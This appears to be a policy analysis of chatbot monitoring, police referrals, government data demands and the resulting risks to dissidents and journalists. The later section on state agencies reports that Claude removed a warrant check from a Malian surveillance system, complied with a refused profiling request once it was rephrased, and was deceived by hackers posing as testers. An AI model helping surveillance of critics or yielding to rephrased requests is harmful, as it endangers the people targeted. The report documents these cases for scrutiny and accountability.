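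This limits what lawmakers can demand. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that railway companies' drug tests counted as government searches even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had removed legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted both the tests and their results. If Congress ordered developers to scan conversations for violent plans, defendants would have a strong argument that the scanning was a government search. Courts might then exclude the evidence, so a law that helped the police stop an attack could also make the attacker harder to convict.

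If developers had to report only threats that their staff had already read, this risk would be much smaller. It would be greater if a court held them liable for threats they should have noticed, because they could avoid liability only by searching harder.

### Sharing information about hackers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their systems for security purposes and share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

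The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and in early 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything a developer shares after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the Act again. Without that protection, companies may still exchange many indicators, but their lawyers have more reason to hesitate.

Even when it is in force, the Act covers hacking but not propaganda, so it does not apply to a network of fake newsrooms that breaks into no one's computer. To share information about such a network, a developer can use a different permission in the Stored Communications Act, which allows it to give account records, but not conversations, to anyone outside government.

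### The European Union

Unlike American law, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting providers to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. Providers must report to the authorities of the member state concerned and supply all the relevant information they have. If they can't identify the country, they may report to Europol, the EU's police agency.

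Article 18 can apply even when the danger is not imminent or the crime is already over. A reviewer who finds a threat credible but not imminent could close the case under OpenAI's criteria, but might have to report the same user in France. Suicide is not a crime, so Article 18 does not apply to users who may harm only themselves.

It is less clear whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information a user provides, at the user's request. A saved chat history seems to fit this definition. But the model's replies do not come from the user, and a conversation that the company keeps for safety checks after the user deletes it does not seem to be stored at the user's request. The EU adopted the Act about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention chatbots.

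Article 18 also does not give a company permission to look for crimes. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor, and under the Act's preamble the reporting duty is not a legal basis for profiling users to identify possible offences. A developer has to find that basis in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires one for each use of personal data.

In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, treat helping the police to prevent and detect crime as its own "legitimate interest", although a legal obligation can justify processing data for that purpose. Article 18 can therefore justify a report more easily than the scanning that led to it. A developer can argue that it scans to enforce its rules and keep its service safe, which are more closely related to its business. The GDPR also lets companies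 use data to protect someone's life, but that ground suits a particular emergency better than the routine screening of millions of people.

Flagged conversations often concern health, politics or crimes, and the GDPR protects such data more strictly than ordinary data. Sending these conversations to the United States requires a separate justification. French authorities learned about the man in Strasbourg from the FBI, but a company bound by Article 18 would have to tell them itself.

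### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canadian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A company may also report to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe a crime is about to happen. The law therefore probably did not prevent OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The political argument has been about whether to make such reports compulsory.

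Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, 2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had described Canada as the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or a law on online harms. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, notes with approval that the government resisted pressure to make police reporting mandatory. A review after five years would consider whether to require such reporting.

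Under the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, chatbot companies would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police. They would also report how many times they had done this, which agencies they told and in what circumstances. The public version would give the number of referrals but leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, so outsiders could not judge whether the referrals were sensible.

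The Commission would also have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The bill refers to reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm, a low threshold that does not mention imminence. Guidelines are not orders, but families suing a company could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

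Section 12 states that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Yet under section 51, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. It can do so only if software checks every message for such statements. No employee has to read these statements, but the same software could easily forward them to staff.

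The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The prediction about monitoring is more convincing than the one about disclosure, because the bill penalises a company that fails to interrupt a dangerous conversation but not one that fails to report it to the police.

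The bill covers systems that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, whatever their purpose. Geist expects this to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* suggests that an assistant restricted to a company's own staff would probably not be covered. Regulations would set the number of users a service must have before the duties apply.

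None of this is law yet. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November, and CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that the bill still had to pass both the House and the Senate. By 5 December only one day of testimony remained, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year. Officials quoted in CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* estimated in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. At that pace the regulator would begin work around the end of 2028.

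### Questions that courts have not decided

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a company. Courts had long held that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a third party. Justice Elena Kagan responded that people don't share private information in this way "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

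The decision does not mention AI, but *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that it undercuts the claim that users give up all privacy by typing into a company's system. That seems right, since a conversation can reveal at least as much as a list of places someone has been. But a lower court could distinguish between location data that a phone records automatically and words that someone chooses to type. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel warned that users might have less protection if a chatbot passes their data to other companies' plug-ins.

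*Chatrie* does not directly restrict referrals. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Court treated the police's demand for the records as the intrusion, and developers make referrals without such a demand. The ruling could even make conversations that developers volunteer more valuable to the police, who now need a warrant for more of the records they request.

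The Court also left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. It was a geofence warrant, which police use to request data on every phone near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn fears an equivalent for chatbots, in which police request data on everyone who entered a certain prompt. The Homeland Security warrant was for only one user, but if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably find many. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

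American courts have not yet decided whether developers owe victims a duty to warn, a central issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. If a court finds such a duty, it will have to decide whether the duty begins when a classifier flags a conversation, when an employee reads it, or only when the employee finds the threat credible.

In Europe, the Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether Article 18 covers a private conversation with a chatbot. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. Canadian courts may also give users more protection than American ones after a referral. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school lawfully searched a teacher's work laptop and gave it to the police, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that officers still needed a warrant to examine it. If the same reasoning applies to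 chatbots, Canadian police could receive a conversation from OpenAI and still need a warrant to read it, unless the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

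## How the same monitoring could be used against dissidents and journalists

The tools that help a developer find a state hacker among its users would also help it find a government's critics. The developer holds users' conversations, knows roughly where they log in from and probably has the names of those who pay. There appears to be no publicly known case of an American developer's chatbot monitoring leading to a dissident's arrest or exposing a journalist's source. People who fear such outcomes point to what governments have already done with email and social media records.

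### A government demands the data

In April 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used his Yahoo email account to send an overseas website a government directive that told reporters not to cover the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese authorities asked Yahoo for the account's IP address, its log-on history and several weeks of email, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2007). Yahoo gave them information that identified Shi, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for revealing state secrets.

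A Yahoo executive told Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The next year Dui Hua, a human rights foundation in San Francisco, uncovered evidence to the contrary. The police request to Yahoo had named the suspected crime as illegally providing state secrets to foreigners, a charge China often brings against dissidents. Yahoo then argued that it could not ask its employees in China to refuse a lawful demand, as JURIST's *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing* (2007) reports.

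Those employees could have gone to prison themselves, so the argument has some force. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided Yahoo's position by not offering their chatbots in China. They cannot avoid the US government's authority in the same way, because they are American companies.

Since 2025 the Department of Homeland Security has sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas for the names of people whose accounts criticised or tracked agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The department can issue these subpoenas without a judge's approval. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them. Government lawyers say the department is investigating threats to its officers. The table gives examples from a list that EFF compiled from court cases and news reports.

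| Date | Company | Whose data the department wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google | A foreign student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest | Google disclosed data about five weeks later |
| September 2025 | Meta | Six accounts documenting immigration enforcement in Southern California | Department withdrew after a court challenge |
| March 2026 | PayPal and Venmo | A racial justice organisation in Minnesota | Company disclosed data within two weeks |
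| April 2026 | Google (YouTube) | Ten accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church | Google objected |
| April 2026 | T-Mobile | Georgia Fort, a Minnesota journalist, and others | T-Mobile disclosed data the same day |

Fort's YouTube account was also among the ten in the demand to Google. Google objected but T-Mobile complied, so a journalist's protection can depend on which company receives the demand.

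The department has usually withdrawn its subpoenas when someone challenged them in court. Steve Loney, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania, thinks it does so to avoid a ruling that would stop it from sending more. In two cases on EFF's list, the government replaced the withdrawn demand with a grand jury subpoena. Grand juries work in secret, so the public is less likely to learn what they obtain. *As Detainees Strike Across the US, Tech Helps Trump Hunt ICE Watchers* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Justice Department also subpoenaed Reddit and X for data on critics of immigration enforcement and told the companies to send it directly to ICE.

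ICE investigators have already obtained a warrant for ChatGPT data in an ordinary criminal case, although none of the demands on EFF's list concerns a chatbot. According to Stanford CIS (2025), an undercover agent was chatting with the suspected administrator of several child-abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of his prompts and the replies. The agent's unit, Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE (Heise's *Precedent*), then sought the user's data from OpenAI. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo, but they were distinctive enough to help investigators request the right account's data.

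Few people would object to that search, which was part of an investigation into grave crimes, but the same method would work against an anonymous critic who posts a screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation. The main obstacle is the need for a warrant. The FBI also obtained one for a suspect's Grok prompts, which Stanford CIS (2026) took as a further sign that federal policy is to get a warrant for AI users' data. However, under OpenAI's rules the government needs only a subpoena to get a name, email address or payment details, and those details may be all it wants if the critic has already published the conversation.

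Monitoring can make a government's demand for user data more revealing. Suppose a developer has summarised an activist's conversations, linked her account to three others and filed them all under suspected political manipulation. A government that obtained the file would learn what she had typed, and also who her associates are and what an investigator thought of them.

Journalists also risk exposing a source. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed New York Times reporters to find out who had told them about security flaws in a plane that Qatar gave to President Trump. Techdirt reports that the department withdrew the subpoenas after a judge pointed out that it had ignored the rules for questioning journalists. If a reporter had pasted leaked material into a chatbot, prosecutors could try to get it from the developer instead. The reporter might have no chance to object, especially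 if a court had forbidden the company to tell anyone.

### A law widens what companies must report

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) already require AI providers to inform the authorities when they discover someone using their service for illegal activities. The provider must also keep the records and warn the user, restrict their access or close their account.

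The measures ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as "fake and harmful information". An essay calling for multi-party elections could fall into several of these categories. Providers must also keep users' inputs confidential, but that rule forbids only illegal disclosure, so it does not protect a user whom the company is legally required to report.

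A second set of Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), when a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Many people outside China would welcome such a rule. The same measures ban rumours and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. To comply, a company has to check conversations for signs of despair and control what its model writes about politics. Once it has software that checks for despair, it could extend that software to users' political views with little extra work.

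Chinese police have punished people for what they made with chatbots. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that in 2023 they detained a man accused of using ChatGPT to invent a news story about a train crash, in one of the first cases under a new law. In June 2026 police in Sichuan announced that they had punished a woman for publishing fake news written by Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports that officers found her post on a routine online patrol. This suggests that they did not need a report from the chatbot's provider, although ByteDance also owns the platform where she posted.

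American law does not require developers to report even a threat of murder, and the EU's reporting duty covers only crimes that endanger someone's life or safety. For the Chinese situation to arise in either place, legislators would have to create or extend a duty to report, then add a category such as extremism or disinformation that officials could apply to their opponents. Courts could strike down such a law, but a company that had already built the scanning system might keep using it.

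### Officials press a company without a legal order

An official who lacks the evidence for a warrant could try to convince a company that a protest organiser was about to hurt someone, since American law allows companies to disclose user data in such an emergency.

No AI developer is known to have given a critic up to the authorities in this way. OpenAI's concessions to Canadian ministers after the Tumbler Ridge shooting suggest that political pressure can change how a developer deals with the police, although most people would support the cause in that case.

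The US government also has a great deal of power over these companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its models for national security reasons, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The order did not concern any user's politics, but a company whose business depends on such decisions has reason to cooperate with smaller requests from officials.

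A company can resist a government demand for users' identities, as Meta did for a time. In September 2025 ICE demanded the names of the people behind Montco Community Watch, a pair of Facebook and Instagram accounts that tracked immigration agents in Pennsylvania. Eight days later, Meta's staff told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority for the demand and that they would do nothing until they knew more about the investigation. But in October Meta told the accounts' owner that it would hand over the information unless someone challenged the demand in court within ten days. The ACLU challenged it, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the demand two days after the hearing.

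EFF's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas* (2026) describes how the public learned of Meta's objections only because EFF sued for government records. EFF acknowledges that companies may want to avoid the administration's anger, but argues that they should refuse openly. If companies resist in private, users can't tell which ones will protect them and may not hear when one stops resisting.

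### An employee sells or leaks access

Saudi Arabia got information about its critics from inside Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, took bribes to pass on users' details, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. Bloomberg Law's *Former Twitter Employee Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) reports that the users had criticised the kingdom and its royal family under false names. Prosecutors said the information could help to identify and locate them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. A judge sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors also charged a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of accounts, but he had already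 left for Saudi Arabia.

No similar case at an AI developer appears to have become public. Staff who investigate misuse would be the most useful to a foreign government, because they search across accounts and work out who owns them. Someone who handles reports on Chinese or Saudi operations might also have a good reason to open a dissident's account, for instance to check whether hackers had taken it over, so an improper search would be hard to tell from a legitimate one.

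Companies can limit how many people can open a conversation, record every search, and have someone outside the team check whether each search belonged to a real case. These controls make secret access riskier for employees, but they might not prevent the first leak, since an employee can remember a name without copying a file.

### Someone files a false report

State-backed operators already use complaints to target critics on social media. The Chinese operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, also planned a mass-reporting campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, particularly those at the Uyghur Post. Anthropic does not say that the campaign went ahead. An Iranian security unit used Claude to build a program for sending mass complaints to Telegram. The Chinese user who wrote about "cyber special operations" claimed that colleagues had filed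 thousands of complaints about one dissident.

The same trick would be harder to use against a chatbot account. Strangers can't see the conversations, so they have nothing to complain about, and the developer can read the conversation to check an accusation. An attacker would do better to steal the dissident's password and type threats into the account. The record would then support the accusation, and to detect the deception, investigators would have to notice that the login or writing style had changed.

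A hostile government could also pretend to be the police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who forged emergency requests the year before. Emergency requests attract forgers because the company has to decide quickly and no judge has signed them. OpenAI's low disclosure rate for such requests suggests that it does not grant them automatically.

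Developers also act on tips from each other. If one company wrongly labels a journalist's domain or email address as part of an influence operation and shares that label, other companies may trust it and close the journalist's accounts too. The journalist would then have to appeal to every company without knowing which one made the mistake.

### The company's definitions drift

A developer could end up monitoring legitimate politics through a series of steps that each seem cautious, without anyone deciding to target a political movement. Suppose it trains a classifier on conversations that reviewers judged extremist. After an attack that the company missed, reviewers start passing on more borderline cases, such as angry posts about immigration or the police. Engineers use those decisions to train the next version, which flags more posts of the same kind.

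Developers can change their rules quickly. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals within about six months, and Anthropic rewrote its rules on political use twice in a little over a year. None of these changes is evidence of political bias, and Anthropic's gave honest campaigners more freedom. But users had no vote on the changes, and outsiders could not see how reviewers applied the new rules.

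Governments can influence the definitions of misuse by deciding whom to call a terrorist. Chinese security officials had Claude produce reports that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and called major human rights organisations hostile forces. OpenAI banned a user, apparently in China, who was promoting a tool to search six social networks for "extremist speech" and for ethnic, religious and political content. An American developer would reject China's list of extremists, but may find it harder to reject one from US agencies, especially if it relies on those agencies for warnings about foreign hackers.

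The company's own interests could also affect whom it regards as a threat. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit organisations that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of them, The Midas Project, said the company wanted to know which of its former employees his group had spoken to and what it had told them. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding some of its critics, which Johnston denied in his own case. The subpoenas were part of litigation, and nobody has shown that OpenAI looked at these critics' ChatGPT accounts. But a company that suspects its critics of secretly working for a rival might be tempted to do so.

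### What states have tried to build with chatbots

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes state agencies and their contractors using Claude to score what people write, connect their identities, summarise the results and recommend what to do about them. Developers do much the same work when they investigate accounts.

A consultant designed a system called Lakana 360 for Mali's intelligence service. It can write a file on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records it uses, but Claude removed the warrant check from this feature at the consultant's request. The system keeps data indefinitely, recognises a person's voice across different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption or a VPN and tries to infer secret meetings. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists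 and opposition figures.

The operation against Uyghurs in Syria began with messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator had Claude turn them into profiles of people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The profiles showed who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China, where the police could pressure them. The operator then approached people who might know about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and offered to pay for reports. Claude refused several requests, including one for help with a covert interrogation, but it translated replies from potential informants as they arrived.

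Other Chinese officials used Claude against people at home and in exile:

- A student at a police academy had it name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from delivering a petition or watching their movements. Claude refused an earlier version of the request, then complied when the user rephrased it.
- A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.
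- An office that monitors religious groups wrote files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, each with a note on what might give officials leverage over the person. It produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts.

In Iran, one security organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A related unit built a Firefox extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but secretly collected the identities of social media users. Both units sent their results to a central system called Arman. A person's file there listed their beliefs and social media accounts and had a tab labelled "action".

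These agencies mostly had to start from public posts, phone records or groups they had infiltrated. A developer's records would be more valuable, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. If an agency also obtained the developer's summaries, it would have much less analysis to do.

### The reply that monitoring exposed these operations

Anthropic learned what these agencies were doing by examining their accounts. If it had kept no conversations, it might have noticed little more than heavy use for software or translation. The Uyghur journalists can now prepare for large numbers of false complaints, and exiles in Vancouver know that a Chinese security bureau wanted to know the route of their march.

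The best example of early detection involves a platform designed to profile people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The platform's operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, political leanings and demographic group. Anthropic banned the account during a pilot and found no evidence that the later stages, which could have included hacking phones, had reached real targets. Its findings matched a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists who had found one of the company's brochures in leaked Colombian military files.

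Monitoring sometimes came too late or failed to interrupt the work. Lakana 360 still runs on the intelligence service's own computers. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude helped across many sessions and no safeguard interrupted it. Anthropic also found that Claude refused openly abusive requests more reliably than requests for software that enables such abuse.

The reply is a strong argument against abolishing monitoring, but the worry about who controls the records remains. An American company can expose a Chinese police bureau at little risk. None of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involves an American agency. There may have been none to report, but readers cannot tell whether the company would publish one about a government that can restrict its products.

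### Why journalists and researchers can look like threat actors

People who study extremists, hackers and propagandists collect the same material as the people they study and often use the same methods. A reporter may read an extremist group's channels under a false name, translate its manifestos and ask a chatbot who its most influential members are. Someone planning to join or imitate the group could do the same.

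| What an investigator sees | Who did it in Anthropic's cases | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting thousands of posts by the writer's politics and location | The operator linked to S2T | A researcher mapping an extremist network |
| Changing known hacking software so that it is harder to recognise | An Iranian hacker | A security tester checking whether antivirus software works |
| Compiling files on members of the European Parliament | A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | A reporter investigating lobbying |
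| Asking for the route of a protest march | A Chinese state security bureau | An organiser or a photographer |
| Using a VPN to reach Claude from China | Chinese police and security staff | A dissident in the same city |

Investigators can look for a known employer, published work or a history of similar projects. These checks favour the staff of large newspapers over freelancers, and an undercover reporter may have hidden every sign of their profession. Asking the user is not enough either. The hackers behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they were testing their clients' defences, so a reviewer now has reason to doubt an honest tester who says the same.

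Dissidents in China and Iran have an additional problem, because Anthropic does not allow people there to use Claude. A writer in Tehran who uses Claude through a VPN is already breaking the rules, so Anthropic can ban the account without deciding whether the writing is harmful. One Iranian hacker built fake pages offering tools to get around censorship and served malicious files to visitors from Iran. A guide to real tools of that kind would use much of the same vocabulary as those pages.

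A mistaken ban is a nuisance for most users, but a journalist may lose months of notes. The damage is much greater if the company also reports the journalist to the authorities. An officer who receives a file on a journalist mistaken for an extremist may learn the names of the journalist's contacts before discovering the mistake.

### What evidence would show that abuse is occurring

A single journalist's ban could be an honest mistake, so it would not prove political abuse. The evidence would be stronger if critics repeatedly lost accounts or received police visits for conduct that the company tolerated in a government's supporters. The timing of a policy change could also be evidence, for instance if a developer changed its definition of extremism soon after meeting officials, and emails showed that the officials had asked for the change.

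The clearest evidence of compelled disclosure being used against dissidents or journalists would be a demand for the chatbot data of someone whose only apparent offence was criticism. Such demands usually become public when a company notifies the user or a court unseals the file. Totals are much less informative. Google received 28,622 subpoenas in the first half of 2025 and Meta received 14,520, according to EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026), but neither company reports how many came from Homeland Security. Reddit does, and reported 21 in the second half of that year. In *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026), Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls on companies to be more open about these numbers. OpenAI counts national security demands separately from those in its main table.

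Many of the summonses rely on a customs law. EFF has sued the Department of Homeland Security to obtain its internal policies, and says the department has never publicly explained why that law allows it to identify people because of their lawful speech. A policy that told agents to look for critics would be stronger evidence of deliberate targeting than even many individual subpoenas.

Voluntary referrals are harder to trace because the user may not be notified. In a criminal case, defence lawyers could find the company's original report and check whether it described a threat or only an opinion. The company's judgement would be suspect if police closed an unusually large share of its referrals about activists or reporters without finding any danger. Leaks by employees would appear in the company's access records as searches for dissidents' names unconnected to any investigation.

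Such evidence can take years to emerge. Shi Tao had been in custody for more than two and a half years when Dui Hua uncovered the police request, and Yahoo had already told Congress that it knew nothing about the nature of the case. The lack of known cases at AI developers is therefore only weak evidence that none have occurred since people began confiding in chatbots.

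## What outside checks developers are subject to

A developer can ban a user or report one to the police without outside approval. Outsiders can judge these decisions only if the company publishes its rules and totals, tells the people affected, hears their appeals or lets an auditor examine its files. The four companies differ most in what they count.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
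|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for going to the police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Permission to disclose, with no fixed test | Company-wide permission | Company-wide permission |
| Number of referrals | Over 200 in July–September 2026 | Not published | Not published for Gemini | Not published for Copilot |
| Number of bans | No worldwide total | 11.4 million in January–June 2026 | Not published for Gemini | Not published for Copilot |
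| Latest government requests | 794 in January–June 2026 | 22 in July–December 2025 | Company-wide totals | 27,412 about consumer accounts in July–December 2025 |
| Notice of a government demand | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | By email, where the law allows | Before disclosure, with exceptions |
| Appeal against a ban | Yes, but no worldwide figures | Yes, with totals | Company-wide process | Company-wide process |
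| Outside audit of bans and referrals | None public; EU audits of ChatGPT will begin | None public | None public for Gemini | None public for Copilot |

Google and Microsoft have published figures for much longer than the other two, but their totals combine chatbots with email, storage and other services, so readers can learn very little from them about Gemini or Copilot.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In January, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 per cent to nearly 11 per cent, while the number of bans grew almost eightfold.

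Neither percentage is a false-positive rate. Few banned users appealed, and many of those who didn't may have been spammers or resellers who opened new accounts instead. Innocent users are more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among all bans is probably below 11 per cent. But there were probably more than 42,000 mistakes, since some innocent people don't bother to appeal and reviewers may wrongly reject some appeals.

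Anthropic also does not break down the bans by reason, so the total could include both state-backed hackers and people banned only for logging in from a country where the company does not offer Claude.

OpenAI hears appeals too, but its transparency page gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. It publishes spreadsheets about its moderation in the EU, as the Digital Services Act requires. These are a poor guide to the number of bans because, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content. EU users can challenge certain decisions through OpenAI's complaints procedure and then go to an outside dispute-settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers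 only some features of Claude.ai.

Companies can also restrict users without banning them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to inform users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that showed a fixation on violence, and that the company might pause an account if this happened several times. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that adults whom OpenAI's software mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through another company, Persona. To correct the mistake, they have to let this second company check who they are.

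### Government requests for user data

Government requests to OpenAI for ChatGPT records grew about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. Requests for the content of conversations rose from 13 to 146 over the same period.

Anthropic reported no requests from the authorities for user data in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content and 20 for other records. It supplied data in response to both content requests, which concerned eight accounts, and to seven of the other 20. It also received seven requests to preserve data while the authorities sought a legal order. These were still its latest figures when it updated its transparency page in July 2026.

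Microsoft gives more detail about outcomes in its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. It reports that it disclosed content in about 5 per cent of the 27,412 consumer cases, disclosed only other records in 61 per cent, rejected 21 per cent and found no data for 13 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic do not separate rejections from searches that found nothing, so readers can't tell whether the company rejected a request or had no data to give.

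Google's totals also need careful interpretation. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that an account named in two requests counts twice, and that a request counts as answered if Google supplies any data, even if it objected to the rest. The FAQ's examples of what Google may disclose cover Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger, but not Gemini.

US law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. A small number of orders can affect many people. Microsoft received fewer than 500 foreign-intelligence orders for content in the first half of 2025, but they covered at least 33,500 accounts.

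OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for late 2025 omit referrals. They also omit which countries requested user data, what crimes those countries were investigating and how much of a user's history they received. Handing over a user's messages would count as one disclosure of content whether it covered ten messages or two years of conversations.

### Notice to the user

A user who learns of a demand for their data in time can challenge it, as the owner of the Montco Community Watch accounts did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise to notify users of demands, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. OpenAI and Microsoft also promise to notify the user after a secrecy order expires. OpenAI (2026) says that in civil lawsuits it will notify users before disclosing their data "where legally possible and appropriate".

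Secrecy orders often prevent companies from telling users about government demands for their data. Such orders accompanied 1,823 of the American demands that Microsoft received in the second half of 2025, or 32 per cent. Microsoft includes these cases in its totals, so the public can see how often the government asked for data in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the same percentage without identifying any investigation.

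None of these promises covers referrals. A company should not warn a man that it has just told the police about his plan to kill someone, but that reason for secrecy usually ends when the police close the case. A developer could promise to notify the user after a fixed period unless the police showed that the danger continued. The user could then correct errors in the file or complain to a privacy regulator.

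### Limits on retention and staff access

Developers often keep conversations longest when the content alarms them. In 2025 Anthropic's rules allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Google kept human-reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

Newer safeguards can require more data retention. Lawfare says Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all data sent to its Mythos and Fable models to help it defend against new attacks. This presumably includes data from business customers who would otherwise have had zero data retention. The authorities can also extend retention. OpenAI's policy is to preserve a user's data for 90 days when an agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 days if the agency asks again.

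OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It does not say how many people can open a conversation or how many conversations they open in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic commission security audits, which test controls such as limits on who can log in to a system, but the auditors would not normally assess whether a reviewer was right to report someone.

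### What checks on other technology companies have achieved

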